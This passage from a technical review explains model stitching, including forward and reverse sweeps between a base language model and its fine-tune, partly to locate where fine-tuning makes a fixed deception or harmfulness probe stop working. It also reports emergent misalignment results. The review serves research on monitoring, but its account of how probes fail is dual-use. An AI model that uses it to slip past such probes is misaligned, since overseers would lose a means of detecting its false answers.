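$$S(u, v) = \Big(\frac{u - v}{3},\; 1\Big)$$

sends red to $(1, 1)$ and green to $(-1, 1)$. A slightly unusual red image at $(2.8, 0.3)$ goes to about $(0.83, 1)$, which is still close to the right target. The stitched model is now a perfect classifier, although nothing about the shape of a digit has entered it.

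The task is harder in a convolutional network, because the same matrix applies at every position on the grid and cannot send each position exactly where it should go. The result only has to be close enough for the receiver to classify correctly, and sometimes it isn't. In VGG19, a network whose early grids are larger, clustered noise stitched erratically into the colour-trained receivers. At one early junction in the worst receiver, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the stitching layer's random start. Smith's group give the larger grids as one possible reason.

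If the stitch depends on clusters, spreading them out should lower its accuracy. Smith and colleagues tested this with a greyscale receiver whose own accuracy was 98%. As they raised the noise around each cluster centre from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 1.0, stitched accuracy fell from 99.7% to 97.3% and then to 96.0%. They could put stitched accuracy above or below the receiver's own by changing the noise level.

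None of this conflicts with Almudévar and Ortega's theorem, which concerns only information about the label. Clustered noise contains all the information there is about its labels, so the penalty should be zero. But two networks can reach the same label from entirely different features of the input. Smith's group describes the stitching layer and the receiver's upper layers together as "a complex but fixed probe" of the source. By that description, a good stitch supports about the same claim as a good refitted probe, namely that the label can be read from the activations at that depth.

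### Photographs and bird song

The digit networks are toy models, so Smith's group repeated the experiment with 50-layer networks. The receivers were a standard ImageNet classifier, a classifier trained on Stylized ImageNet (photographs altered so that shape predicts the category but texture does not), and a classifier trained to identify ten bird species from spectrograms of their songs. The table gives each stitched model's percentage accuracy on the source's kind of data.

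| Source and receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) into bird song | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

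Each column is labeled with the part of the receiver just after the junction. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except for the Stylized receiver, whose baseline is its higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet.

The noise result carries over to 1,000 classes from the third block onward. In the bird-song experiment, the stitched model beats the baseline only at the last junction, where all that remains of the receiver is a linear classifier. A stitching layer there amounts to a new linear classifier fitted on the ImageNet network's final activations, which unsurprisingly separate ten kinds of photograph. The Stylized network did not stitch into the ImageNet one at any depth, perhaps because it was already the weaker classifier. Smith's group ran each of these experiments once, without tuning, and they rest their claims on the digit experiments, where they controlled what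 each network could have learned.

They conclude that a stitch can succeed between networks that use different information, so success alone cannot show that two networks use the same information. The networks with different random seeds that stitched together successfully may well share features, but their stitching scores would have been high even if they didn't.

### Activations the receiver never sees

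Hernandez's group had suspected that task-trained stitching layers feed the receiver abnormal activations, and Balogh and Jelasity found a way to check. They trained ten residual networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and began with a test that any similarity measure should pass. For each layer, they found the layer that the measure scored as most similar. Within one network, this should be the layer itself, and between two networks with different seeds, it should be the layer at the same depth. The table shows how often each method gave the expected answer.

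| Method | Same network, residual | Same network, transformer | Different seeds, residual | Different seeds, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

The failures within a single network are the most striking, because a stitching layer that changes nothing matches a layer to itself perfectly. Balogh and Jelasity started training from that solution, but training on the task moved the stitching layer away from it. Afterwards, a network layer often appeared to match some other layer better than it matched itself.

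They then trained a separate detector for each layer to distinguish the activations the layer normally produces from those caused by unrelated images. A detector score of 0.5 means the stitched activations look normal, and 1 means the detector can separate them completely from normal ones. For task-loss matching, many scores were close to 1 even though the stitched models were highly accurate. The stitched activations looked normal mainly when an early layer was joined to itself or to its counterpart. Some were abnormal even when source and receiver were the same layer of the same network.

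Direct matching, by contrast, reached high accuracy only when the activations looked normal, which is the main reason Balogh and Jelasity prefer it. Its objective is to reproduce what the receiver's upper layers normally get, so the objective doesn't reward unusual inputs that happen to work. Its scores also correlated with how well a linear probe could classify from the same activations. Across three image datasets and two architectures, the rank correlation was between 0.67 and 0.89, which was steadier than for any of the purely geometric scores.

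The detectors do not show how the receiver's upper layers process the abnormal activations, so "hacking" is still partly an interpretation. Direct matching is also not much use for identifying depth in a transformer. Between transformers with different seeds, it picked the right layer 12% of the time when scored by accuracy, hardly better than guessing. Language models are also transformers, but Balogh and Jelasity tested only image classifiers and say they don't know how far the problem extends.

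### A stitch that tests what the source ignores

Direct matching does not fully answer the objection about colour and shape either. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, stitched a network that relied on a planted shortcut into a normal one. At deep junctions, even direct matching scored the two as highly similar. They argue that every ordinary stitch has the same weakness, because it tests only whether the receiver can use what the source provides, not whether the two networks ignore the same things.

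Their method begins by constructing, for each training image $x$, a second image $x'$ that the source can't distinguish from it at the junction:

$$\frac{\lVert f_{\le i}(x') - f_{\le i}(x) \rVert}{\lVert f_{\le i}(x) \rVert} \le \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a small tolerance. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels over 200 steps until the source's activations nearly match. The stitching layer then trains on these constructed images, with the receiver's own response to $x'$ as the target, and the experimenters test the result on real images.

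If the receiver also responds to $x$ and $x'$ in the same way, the targets are the ones it would have given for the real image, and the stitch works. If the receiver depends on something that the source ignores, $x'$ will usually lack it. If the source detects only colour, for instance, $x'$ might be a red image with no legible digit, and a digit network's response to that image carries no information about the digit in $x$. The stitching layer then learns from useless targets and does badly on real images. The method needs targets that come from the receiver, such as its activations or output probabilities. True labels would not work, because they don't depend on how the receiver responds to $x'$.

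In the main test, the receiver was a CIFAR-10 network. The four sources were the receiver itself, a network with a different seed, one trained with a self-supervised objective, and a "shortcut" network trained on images in which a coloured pixel revealed the category. Athanasiadis and colleagues measured how closely the stitched model's output probabilities agreed with the receiver's on each image. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement at deep junctions for all four sources. With the new method, agreement fell faster the more a source's training differed from the receiver's, and for the shortcut network it soon fell to chance level.

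In a second test, the experimenters added pixel patterns that were absent from both networks' training data. Agreement dropped when they swapped the patterns between categories, which showed that ordinary stitching layers had learned to exploit them. The new method removed most of this effect. The experimenters also reexamined an earlier finding that networks trained to resist adversarial images are functionally similar to normally trained ones, and found differences that ordinary stitching had missed.

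The method separates the networks that Smith's group said a good measure should separate. But Athanasiadis's group acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to compare it with, so they judged it by whether the results matched their expectations. It failed one basic check: when they stitched a large vision transformer to itself using its output probabilities as targets, training failed to find the trivial solution of leaving the activations unchanged. The best targets varied with the architecture, and on transformers the targets that gave the highest agreement also let the stitching layer exploit more of the planted patterns.

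All these experiments used image classifiers. A language model's input consists of discrete tokens, which can't be changed in small steps as pixels can, so constructing $x'$ for a prompt would need a different procedure.

### What this means for a curve over depth

Stitching the Colour network into the Digit network gave high accuracy at all five junctions, even though one network responds to colour and the other to shape. High accuracy at every depth, usually read as evidence that two networks do the same thing at each stage, may therefore show only that the label is available throughout the source network and that a trained layer can deliver it. The range of depths with high accuracy also depends on the kind of layer the experimenter permits. In *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, Traft (2026) used larger, nonlinear layers to connect the lower part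 of a convolutional network to the upper part of a transformer, with accuracy close to that of the original models.

A curve can also be flat because the experimenter measured the wrong thing. In *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied particle-physics classifiers that identify jets, or sprays of particles, produced by top quarks. One network received every particle in a jet. The other had the same design but received a summary that left out most of the radiation. They stitched the lower layers of the second into the upper layers of the first. At all five depths, the stitched model's AUC was about 99% of the first network's. But with the threshold set to keep half of the top-quark jets, the first network let through one background jet in 291, while the stitched models let through one in 128 to 136. The deficit came from 0.6% of the background jets, too few to affect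 the AUC much.

A trained stitching layer also led to a correct diagnosis here, because the question was whether the source contained the needed information, which stitching can measure. Rai and Ganguly wanted to know whether the second network performed worse because its lower layers lacked information or because its upper layers used it badly. At each depth, they fed the second network's lower-layer activations through a trained map into the first network's upper layers, and through the same kind of map into the second network's own upper layers. The first network's upper layers did no worse with these activations than the second network's own, but neither came near 291, so they concluded that the lower layers lacked information. When they put the omitted radiation back and retrained, the second network's figure rose from 136 to 248.

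Their controls also show that a curve can slope when there is nothing to find. Stitched to itself, the first network kept 29% of its background rejection at the shallowest junction and 93% at the deepest. Both halves came from the same network, so the slope came from the method, which replaced a whole sequence of vectors with a single one. Similarly, the result for clustered noise jumped from 4% to 97% between the second and third blocks of the ImageNet network. An investigator might take that jump for the depth at which the source starts to compute the category, even though the noise has no layers.

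Poor optimisation can also produce a slope. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched together DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two large vision transformers that differ in training data and objective. The table gives accuracy on a satellite-image task for two versions of the same stitching layer, one trained only on the task and one trained first to reproduce SigLIP2's final features and then on the task.

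| Junction at layer | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 25.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Final features, then task | 51.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |

The first row suggests that the models are badly mismatched near the bottom, but the second row has less than half the slope with the same two models and the same stitching layer design. Mai and colleagues explain that at a shallow junction the training signal must pass back through many frozen layers before it reaches the only trainable weights. Direct matching left only a tiny error at the junction but a much larger one in the final features, especially for shallow stitches, probably because the frozen layers amplified it. Both effects make shallow stitches look worse than they need to.

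A failed task-loss stitch may only reflect poor training of the stitching layer, as with some of the random starts that Csiszárik and colleagues tried. Balogh and Jelasity still accept such a failure as evidence of a real difference. An investigator can stitch each model to itself at the same depths to see how the method alone affects the curve.

A trained stitching layer can also undo the change that the investigator is trying to locate. In the three-coordinate example of a probe that stopped working, the fine-tuned model had moved the property from the first coordinate to the third, and an affine stitching layer can move it back. Suppose an investigator uses a stitching layer to feed the output of the fine-tuned model's lower layers into the base model's upper layers, then applies the fixed probe somewhere above the junction. If the stitching layer has learned to supply activations in the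 form that the base model's upper layers normally receive, the probe may start working again at every depth.

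## Joining a base model directly to its own fine-tune

Researchers who hold the third view can accept most of the case against trained stitching layers, because they don't use them. A fine-tune starts from its base model's weights, so unless training has changed those weights a lot, each coordinate of its residual stream should still mean roughly what it meant in the base model. The experimenter can then pass activations across the junction unchanged, with no layer there that could learn the task, repair the activations or get stuck in training.

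### Inherited coordinates

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023), an early use of direct stitching on language models, traced a difference between text classifiers to certain layers. It studied 100 classifiers that an earlier group had fine-tuned from a single pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The classifiers differed only in the random initialization of their final classifying layer and the order of their training examples, and they did about equally well on the ordinary test. On a harder test set, built to catch models that rely on overlapping words, some used syntax with fair success and others failed badly.

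Brown's group took the ten classifiers that did best on the harder set and the ten that did worst, stitched together all 190 pairs, and measured their accuracy on the ordinary test. Stitching in the lower layers barely reduced accuracy. When the bottom model supplied more than 75% of the layers, stitches between a syntax classifier and a word-overlap classifier lost significant accuracy, while stitches within either group still lost almost none. The within-group stitches are the control, showing that joining two fine-tunes near the top does not in itself reduce accuracy. Brown and colleagues concluded that the classifiers share their early features and differ in the final layers.

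They left out the stitching layer because it mainly undoes symmetries, such as the same neurons appearing in a different order, and separate fine-tunes of one pretrained model do not seem to differ in that way. As evidence, they cite work in which averaging the weights of several such fine-tunes improved accuracy, which would be unlikely if the neurons were in a different order in each model.

Tsatsos measured how far the coordinates drift in larger models, using four base models and two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model distilled from a stronger one. On identical raw text, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average harmful one differed by 17° to 35° between each base model and its successors. The base model's probe still worked on the successors, with AUC changing by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the prompts used to develop it and by between −0.015 and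 +0.053 on an independent set. For the distilled models, the rotation alone should have left the probe with 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes, but it kept 88% to 98%. In those models the harmfulness direction had moved about as far as 38 control directions unrelated to safety, so the drift was general.

Shared coordinates are therefore an approximation, though a good one in these families. But the successor models in these families were ordinary ones. A fine-tune that evades a probe may differ from its base model precisely along the probed direction, even if the rest of the space has changed little.

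A direct stitch also closes the route by which clustered noise passed for a compatible network. A trained layer could carry each class's centre $\mu_k$ to a point $t_k$ that the receiver assigns to that class. A direct stitch moves nothing, so the two must already match:

$$\mu_k \approx t_k.$$

A direct stitch works only if the lower layers put each class where the upper layers expect it. If fine-tuning taught the lower layers to recognise a class by a new cue but write the result in the same place as before, the stitch would still work and the experimenter would not notice the new cue.

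Joining the models directly makes failure harder to interpret. If the fine-tune has moved a property to a new direction and its upper layers have learned to read it there, feeding them from the base model's lower layers will fail, even though both models do the same job. This is a nuisance when comparing the models' functions, but it is useful when investigating a fixed probe, because the probe is also tied to the base model's coordinates. A harmless rotation that defeats the probe is one of the things the investigator wants to find.

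### Forward and reverse stitches

Write $B_l$ for block $l$ of the base model, $F_l$ for block $l$ of the fine-tune, and $L$ for the number of blocks. The forward stitch at depth $k$ puts base blocks below and fine-tuned blocks above, and the reverse stitch does the opposite:

$$\mathrm{Forward}_k = F_L \circ \cdots \circ F_{k+1} \circ B_k \circ \cdots \circ B_1$$

$$\mathrm{Reverse}_k = B_L \circ \cdots \circ B_{k+1} \circ F_k \circ \cdots \circ F_1$$

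The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, stays with the lower blocks, and the final normalisation and output map stay with the upper blocks. A forward stitch tests whether replacing the fine-tuned model's lower layers with the base model's removes the fine-tuned behaviour. A reverse stitch tests whether putting the fine-tuned lower layers into the base model introduces that behaviour. A sweep repeats the stitch at successive depths $k$ and plots the result against $k$. The flip depth is the depth at which the measured effect crosses the midpoint between its values in the two parent models.

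Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, ran forward sweeps on thirteen pairs of models and found that stitched models usually don't produce nonsense, even though nothing in fine-tuning prepares the upper blocks for base activations. On one set of 100 prompts, at most 10% of the stitched responses were degenerate (empty, looping or unrelated to the prompt) in five of six pairs of base and aligned models. The sixth pair, Llama-2-7B and its chat version, gave 52%, with degenerate responses starting at about 30% of the depth. Direct compatibility therefore needs to be checked for each pair, even when one model is known to be fine-tuned from the other.

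They also checked that the upper layers respond to the content of the base activations and not just to a disturbance. A version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 35% of the time, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Supplying the original model's activations cut this rate to 19% after layer 8, 4% after layer 10, and 3% or less from layer 12 on. Random noise as large as the difference between the two models' activations left the rate between 23% and 39%, as did the same difference turned in a random direction.

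### Swapping one layer's activations

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) is a sweep of this kind, although it appears to test layers singly. It compared Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of responses, where human raters had preferred one response in each pair. Chaudhury replaced the base model's hidden states at one layer with the tuned model's, then recalculated the margin between the log-probability of the preferred response and that of the rejected one. Swaps at the middle layers raised the margin most, while swaps at early and late layers did little. A sparse regression of the gain on the distance between the two models' activations kept only layer 8. Putting the base model's hidden states into the tuned model had minimal effect.

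The title's conclusion is stronger than the method supports. The hidden state after layer 8 contains everything that layers 1 to 8 have added to the residual stream. Moving it at every token position is a reverse stitch at depth 8, so the effect includes the contributions of layers 1 to 7 and can't be attributed to layer 8 alone.

The peak is also odd. In a full swap after the last layer, the base model contributes only its final normalisation and output map, so the effect should be close to the whole difference between the models. If late swaps have little effect while middle swaps have a large one, either the swap missed some of the relevant positions or the middle hybrids prefer the chosen response more strongly than the tuned model does. Either way, the height of the curve doesn't measure how much each layer contributes. The regression coefficient was also negative (−0.18), so pairs whose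 layer-8 activations differed more between the models tended to gain less from the swap.

Chaudhury also found that four directions were enough to reproduce the effect at layer 9, with a mean gain of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. This may mean that preference training makes a simple change. It may also mean that the four directions mostly hold what all tokens have in common, in which case the gain would depend little on the particular prompt. The study used only one pair of small models and 80 examples, so the result is little more than a reason to look at the middle layers of other models.

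### Running the sweep under a probe

These studies measured a stitched model's output: its accuracy, its choice of words, or the text it generated. An investigator of probe evasion needs a different measurement, namely the score of the fixed probe inside the stitched model. Let the probe, with weights $w$ and offset $b$, sit after block $p$. For a forward stitch at a depth $k$ below $p$, its score on a text $x$ is

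$$s_k(x) = w \cdot \big(F_p \circ \cdots \circ F_{k+1} \circ B_k \circ \cdots \circ B_1\big)(x) + b.$$

Blocks above $p$ don't appear in the formula, because a block can only affect activations above itself. At any junction from $p$ upwards, all the blocks that the probe depends on come from the base model, and the score is exactly the base model's score. Those junctions carry no information about the probe. (They do make a good test of the code, since any variation there is a bug.)

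The construction fixes both ends of the curve. At $k = 0$ the score is the fine-tune's, apart from any change in the embedding, and at $k = p$ it is the base model's. If the probe works on one model and fails on the other, the curve must cross the halfway mark somewhere between these ends, so the crossing itself is not a finding. Its position and steepness may be informative, as may any scores outside the range between the two models' own scores.

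Suppose a model has eight blocks, with a probe after block 6. Fine-tuning affects the probe's score only through its change to block 3, which lowers the score from +1.5 to −0.7 on a prompt that the model answers falsely.

| Junction after block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward stitch | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
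| Reverse stitch | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Both curves flip at block 3, and the last three columns could not have had different values. Real curves are rarely this clean, and the two directions may flip at different depths.

The flip depth can't exceed $p$, so it depends partly on where the investigator put the probe. With a probe after layer 10 of 32, the flip will always fall in the bottom third of the network. To guard against mistaking the probe's position for a fact about the fine-tune, the investigator can fit base-model probes at several layers and sweep beneath each one.

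The first layer at which the fixed probe fails doesn't necessarily show which blocks cause the failure. Suppose the probe works after layer 10 and fails after layer 20. The cause may be changes to blocks 11 to 20. But blocks 1 to 10 may instead have changed something that the layer-10 probe doesn't measure, which later blocks, even if unchanged by fine-tuning, turn into a difference that defeats the layer-20 probe. The forward stitch at depth 10, which runs the base model's blocks up to 10 and the fine-tuned blocks after that, separates these cases. If the layer-20 probe still fails, fine-tuned blocks 11 to 20 are enough to defeat it, whereas if it works again, they are not enough on base input.

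The sweep takes little compute. The investigator runs the base model once, saves the residual stream after each block, and feeds each saved state through the remaining fine-tuned blocks up to the probe. With the probe after block 16, this means running 16 base blocks and 120 fine-tuned blocks per prompt, or a little over four full passes through a 32-block model.

A sweep of junctions below the probe tests only half of the definition of evasion. Whether the stitched model still gives false answers depends on all $L$ blocks, so the behaviour needs its own curve, with junctions up to the last block. The two curves can flip at different depths. If the probe recovers at depth 6 but the false answers stop only at depth 20, the stitched model still gives false answers at junctions between those depths, and the probe detects them.

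### When the models write their own text

The argument about blocks above the probe holds only if every model runs on the same text. Many deception probes instead score the tokens of a model's own answer. The upper blocks can then affect a probe far below them, because they affect which word the model writes next, and that word is fed into the bottom of the network on the following step. A change confined to block 30 could lower the score of a probe at layer 12 by making the model write different sentences. Junctions above the probe would then matter, and a probe at layer 12 could have a flip depth of 30.

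The remedy is to give every stitched model the same text. The investigator can score only the prompt, or run each one over the same set of answers. The fine-tune's own false answers are the natural choice, since the probe should have flagged them. The base model might never have written these answers, so the investigator should first check that the fixed probe can flag them in the base model's activations.

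An experiment by Sharma and Trivedi shows how much a curve can depend on whether generated tokens are stitched too. They normally replaced activations at every token, including those the stitched model had generated, but in a second version they replaced them only in the prompt. For the model trained on bad medical advice, the two versions agreed down to about 65% of the depth, with 0% to 4% harmful answers at layers 10 to 18. At deeper junctions, the prompt-only version gave harmful answers at almost the original rate, while the full version stayed at zero. This is probably because a deep prompt-only stitch leaves most of the network untouched. The generated tokens pass through fine-tuned blocks at every layer, and below the junction they attend to fine-tuned states of the prompt.

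Formatting raises the same problem. A chat model normally receives the user's message wrapped in special tokens, while a base model receives plain text. Laubrock found that Google's post-trained Gemma 3 12B scored a $d'$ of 0.68 on one judgment with a plain prompt and 0.27 with its chat format. Different formats alone will make a base model and its fine-tune differ, so the sweep should use one format throughout.

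### Authorship judgments in Apertus and OLMo 2

Laubrock made the most detailed direct stitches between a base model and its fine-tune, using a judgment that fine-tuning made worse. The models read German summaries of textbook chapters, 119 written by people and 119 by ChatGPT, and had to say in one word whether the author was human or an AI. Laubrock scored each text by the log-odds of the two answers. Here a positive $d'$ means that AI texts got more "AI-like" scores than human ones.

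Probes could read the information from the models' activations, reaching a median $d'$ of 3.70 out of a maximum of 3.73, and a classifier that counted words did about as well. The models' own answers were close to chance and fell further during supervised fine-tuning. Both Apertus and OLMo 2 have 32 layers, and Laubrock joined the base and fine-tuned versions of each directly.

| Model | Lower layers | Upper layers | $d'$ of the answers |
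|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Base | Base | +0.43 |
| Apertus | Fine-tune | Fine-tune | −0.04 |
| Apertus | Base, first 8 | Fine-tune | +0.59 |
| Apertus | Fine-tune, first 8 | Base | −0.50 |
| OLMo 2 | Base | Base | −0.12 |
| OLMo 2 | Fine-tune | Fine-tune | −0.50 |
| OLMo 2 | Base, first 16 | Fine-tune | −0.01 |
| OLMo 2 | Fine-tune, first 6 | Base | −0.48 |

In Apertus, replacing the fine-tuned model's bottom eight layers with the base model's was enough to restore the base model's performance, even though all 24 layers above were fine-tuned. The reverse swap ruined it. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model turns a finished judgment into a word, performance would have depended on the upper layers. Moving the join in smaller steps showed that the change built up over layers 3 to 8 in Apertus and layers 1 to 14 in OLMo 2.

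Several checks suggest that the stitching itself did little damage. The stitched models predicted ordinary text well. At the ends of the sweep, where a stitched model should match one of its parents, its $d'$ was within 0.05 of the parent's in 15 of 16 cases. Laubrock also cites high CKA scores between the versions, but adds that such scores are biased upward with so few texts.

Some stitched models did not behave like a mixture of their parents, however. Both Apertus hybrids in the table fall outside their parents' range of −0.04 to +0.43. A hybrid with just the first fine-tuned layer under 31 base layers reached +0.73. Of the 18 hybrids of each model that Laubrock tested on these summaries, six for Apertus and four for OLMo 2 fell reliably outside their parents' range. The Apertus hybrid at −0.50 also put only 39% of its probability on the two permitted answers, against 68% for the base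 model and 83% for the fine-tune, which suggests that it was partly failing to follow the task.

To see whether stitching always pushes hybrids outside their parents' range, Laubrock repeated it on a judgment that fine-tuning had barely changed, the truth of simple factual statements. None of 14 hybrids for Apertus and one of 14 for OLMo 2 fell reliably outside the range, and the largest deviation was 0.08. But the models were good at that task and near chance on authorship, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. Laubrock acknowledges that the proper control would be a near-chance judgment that fine-tuning had not changed, and did not run one. An investigator running a sweep under a probe should therefore plot both parents on the same axes and distrust a flip depth read from a curve that goes outside their range.

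Laubrock cautions that although the weights in the early layers are sufficient to carry the difference into a network otherwise taken from the other model, this does not show that the network computes the difference in those layers. The fine-tuned early layers might supply a slightly altered signal that later layers, even unmodified ones, turn into a worse judgment. Sun and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe patching between models as finding where information takes effect, and Zhou's swaps showed that later changes can depend on earlier ones.

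The sufficiency result did not fully hold on a second set of texts either. On short chat messages, eight base layers again restored the base model's level in Apertus, but it took 16 fine-tuned layers, rather than eight, to produce the fine-tune's decline.

The flip depth also varied with the behaviour. Laubrock stitched the same two pairs of models and tested them on negated statements, where fine-tuning had repaired the answers. Using the first eight base layers left the repair intact in both. With the first 12, Apertus lost most of the repair ($d'$ fell from the maximum of 4.15 to 1.33), and with the first 16 both models lost all of it. So in Apertus, the same round of fine-tuning changed one judgment mainly through layers 3 to 8 and another mainly through layers 9 to 16. An investigator can therefore infer little about a probe for one behaviour from the flip depth found with another.

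Results for other models were less clear. Laubrock stitched Gemma 3 4B on a third judgment, whether a hotel review was genuine, and found effects in the middle and upper layers that were not additive. The probability on the permitted answers also varied strongly. The effect to be located was small in this model, and its internal states had moved further from the base model's than those of Apertus or OLMo 2.

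### Which token positions carry the difference

A direct stitch replaces the residual stream at every token position. An experimenter can instead replace it only at chosen positions to test where along the prompt the difference lies. This matters for probes because a probe is fitted to particular positions and doesn't use the rest.

Laubrock exchanged states after layer 16 between the two versions of each model. Exchanging them at the summary tokens had almost no effect. The fine-tuned Apertus stayed near chance (−0.11) with the base model's summary states, and the base model kept its score of +0.43 with the fine-tune's. Exchanging states at the tokens after the summary, which held the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference between the versions. The fine-tune rose to +0.41 and the base model fell to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. By the middle of the network,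 then, the versions differed in the information from the summary held at later tokens, rather than in the states of the summary itself.

In OLMo 2, the states of the summary carried none of the difference at any layer that Laubrock tested. In Apertus, they carried between a fifth and two thirds of it in most of the lower layers, and none from layer 14 up.

Negated statements showed more clearly how information moves along the prompt. In OLMo 2, the fine-tune's states at the statement itself transferred 82% of the repair to the base model at layer 12, 33% at layer 16 and none from layer 20. The share transferred by the positions after the statement rose from 37% at layer 12 to 97% at layer 16. Fine-tuning had changed how the model represents a negated statement, and attention then copied the result to later positions. An experimenter who looked only at layer 20 would have placed the change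 at the end of the prompt. Laubrock notes that a patch transfers everything a position has collected from the layers below, and that a direct stitch is a patch at all positions, so the two methods do not confirm each other independently.

### Where a base model's probe still works

Laubrock also took six base models and their final post-trained versions, trained authorship probes on one version of each model, and tested them on the other. The loss is the drop in $d'$ compared with a probe trained and tested on the same version. At the tokens of the text, the average loss was at most 0.15 at every depth. Many of those probes had the maximum score, which can hide a small loss. Scores on the short chats were low enough for a loss to show, but the largest for any model was only 0.16.

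At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the loss grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Most of this loss occurred because the authorship signal had moved within the activations. Refitted probes could still decode authorship at that position, though in four of the six families they did so less well than before on at least one set of texts. Ordinary post-training can therefore leave a fixed probe working on the text while badly weakening the same kind of probe a few tokens later. A truly fixed probe might do even worse, because Laubrock rescaled each model's activations by that model's own averages and spreads, which hides any overall shift.

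A probe can weaken without much change in the model's behaviour. In a further experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 with about 2,000 extra authorship questions with random answers. The model's judgments barely changed, but on newspaper texts the loss at the last token reached 0.86 in the upper third of the network, compared with 0.22 for a version trained without the extra questions. When the extra questions had correct answers, the loss was 2.09.

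These results suggest that a sweep scored by a probe would be more informative at the last token than at the text tokens. A fixed probe hardly fails at the text tokens of these models, so its scores at the two ends of the curve would be nearly equal. At the last token, a probe fitted after layer 24 of a base model would give 23 informative junctions. Laubrock scored the stitched models by their answers and tested the probes only on whole models, so the probe's curve across junctions is still missing. It may differ from the curve for the answers, because the layers that spoil the judgment in Apertus may not be the ones that rotate the probed direction.

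## Does the flip depth show where the change is computed?

If a forward sweep flips at layer 8, using base blocks for the bottom eight layers is enough to remove the fine-tuned effect, but this doesn't establish that fine-tuning acts at layer 8. The flip could come from one large change in block 8, or from a change in block 8 that has an effect only through a changed block much higher up. To tell these cases apart, we also need the reverse stitch and a way to compare the two stitches.

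### Four scores at one junction

At any junction there are four models to score: the base model, the fine-tune, the forward stitch and the reverse stitch. Call their scores $B$, $D$ (for descendant), $F$ and $R$. Zhou uses them to test whether the fine-tuned upper layers have the same effect on any input. With base layers below, replacing the base upper layers with fine-tuned ones moves the score from $B$ to $F$. With fine-tuned layers below, the same replacement moves it from $R$ to $D$. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

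$$C = (D - R) - (F - B) = B + D - F - R.$$

If $C$ is zero, the fine-tuned upper layers shift the score by the same amount whether the lower layers are original or fine-tuned. Otherwise, the shift depends on how fine-tuning changed the lower layers.

The changes to separate blocks might simply add. Suppose the change to block $i$ adds a fixed amount $c_i$ to the score, whatever the other blocks do. With the junction after block $k$,

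$$D = B + \sum_{i=1}^{L} c_i, \qquad F = B + \sum_{i>k} c_i, \qquad R = B + \sum_{i\le k} c_i.$$

Adding $F$ and $R$ counts $B$ twice and each block's amount once, so $F + R = B + D$ and $C$ is zero at every junction. The forward and reverse curves are then mirror images about the midpoint between $B$ and $D$, so they flip at the same depth. The step in either curve at a block is that block's contribution.

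A zero at a single junction proves less, because two interacting blocks that both lie below the junction always change together in these stitches. Their interaction appears in $C$ only at junctions that separate them. An investigator should therefore calculate $C$ at every depth, which takes no further model runs once both sweeps are complete.

### A four-block example

For example, fine-tuning might lower a probe's score from $B = 2$ to $D = -1$ in a network of four blocks, with a midpoint of 0.5. In the additive version, the change to block 2 contributes −2 and the change to block 4 contributes −1. In the interacting version, the fine-tuned block 2 writes a marker that doesn't itself affect the score, and the fine-tuned block 4 subtracts 3 from the score only when the marker is present. The base versions of these blocks do neither.

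| Junction after block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, forward | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Additive, reverse | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Additive, $C$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interacting, forward | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Interacting, reverse | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Interacting, $C$ | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

In the additive version, both curves flip at block 2, which contributes the most. But the flip depth leaves out block 4's contribution, and it would have been the same if all four blocks had contributed −0.75 each. The whole curve shows how much each block contributes.

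In the interacting version, the forward stitch flips at block 2 and the reverse stitch at block 4. An investigator with only one of these curves would attribute the evasion to the block where that curve flips. The changes in both blocks are necessary, and the subtraction happens in block 4. At the junctions between the two flips, $C$ is −3, the whole difference between the models.

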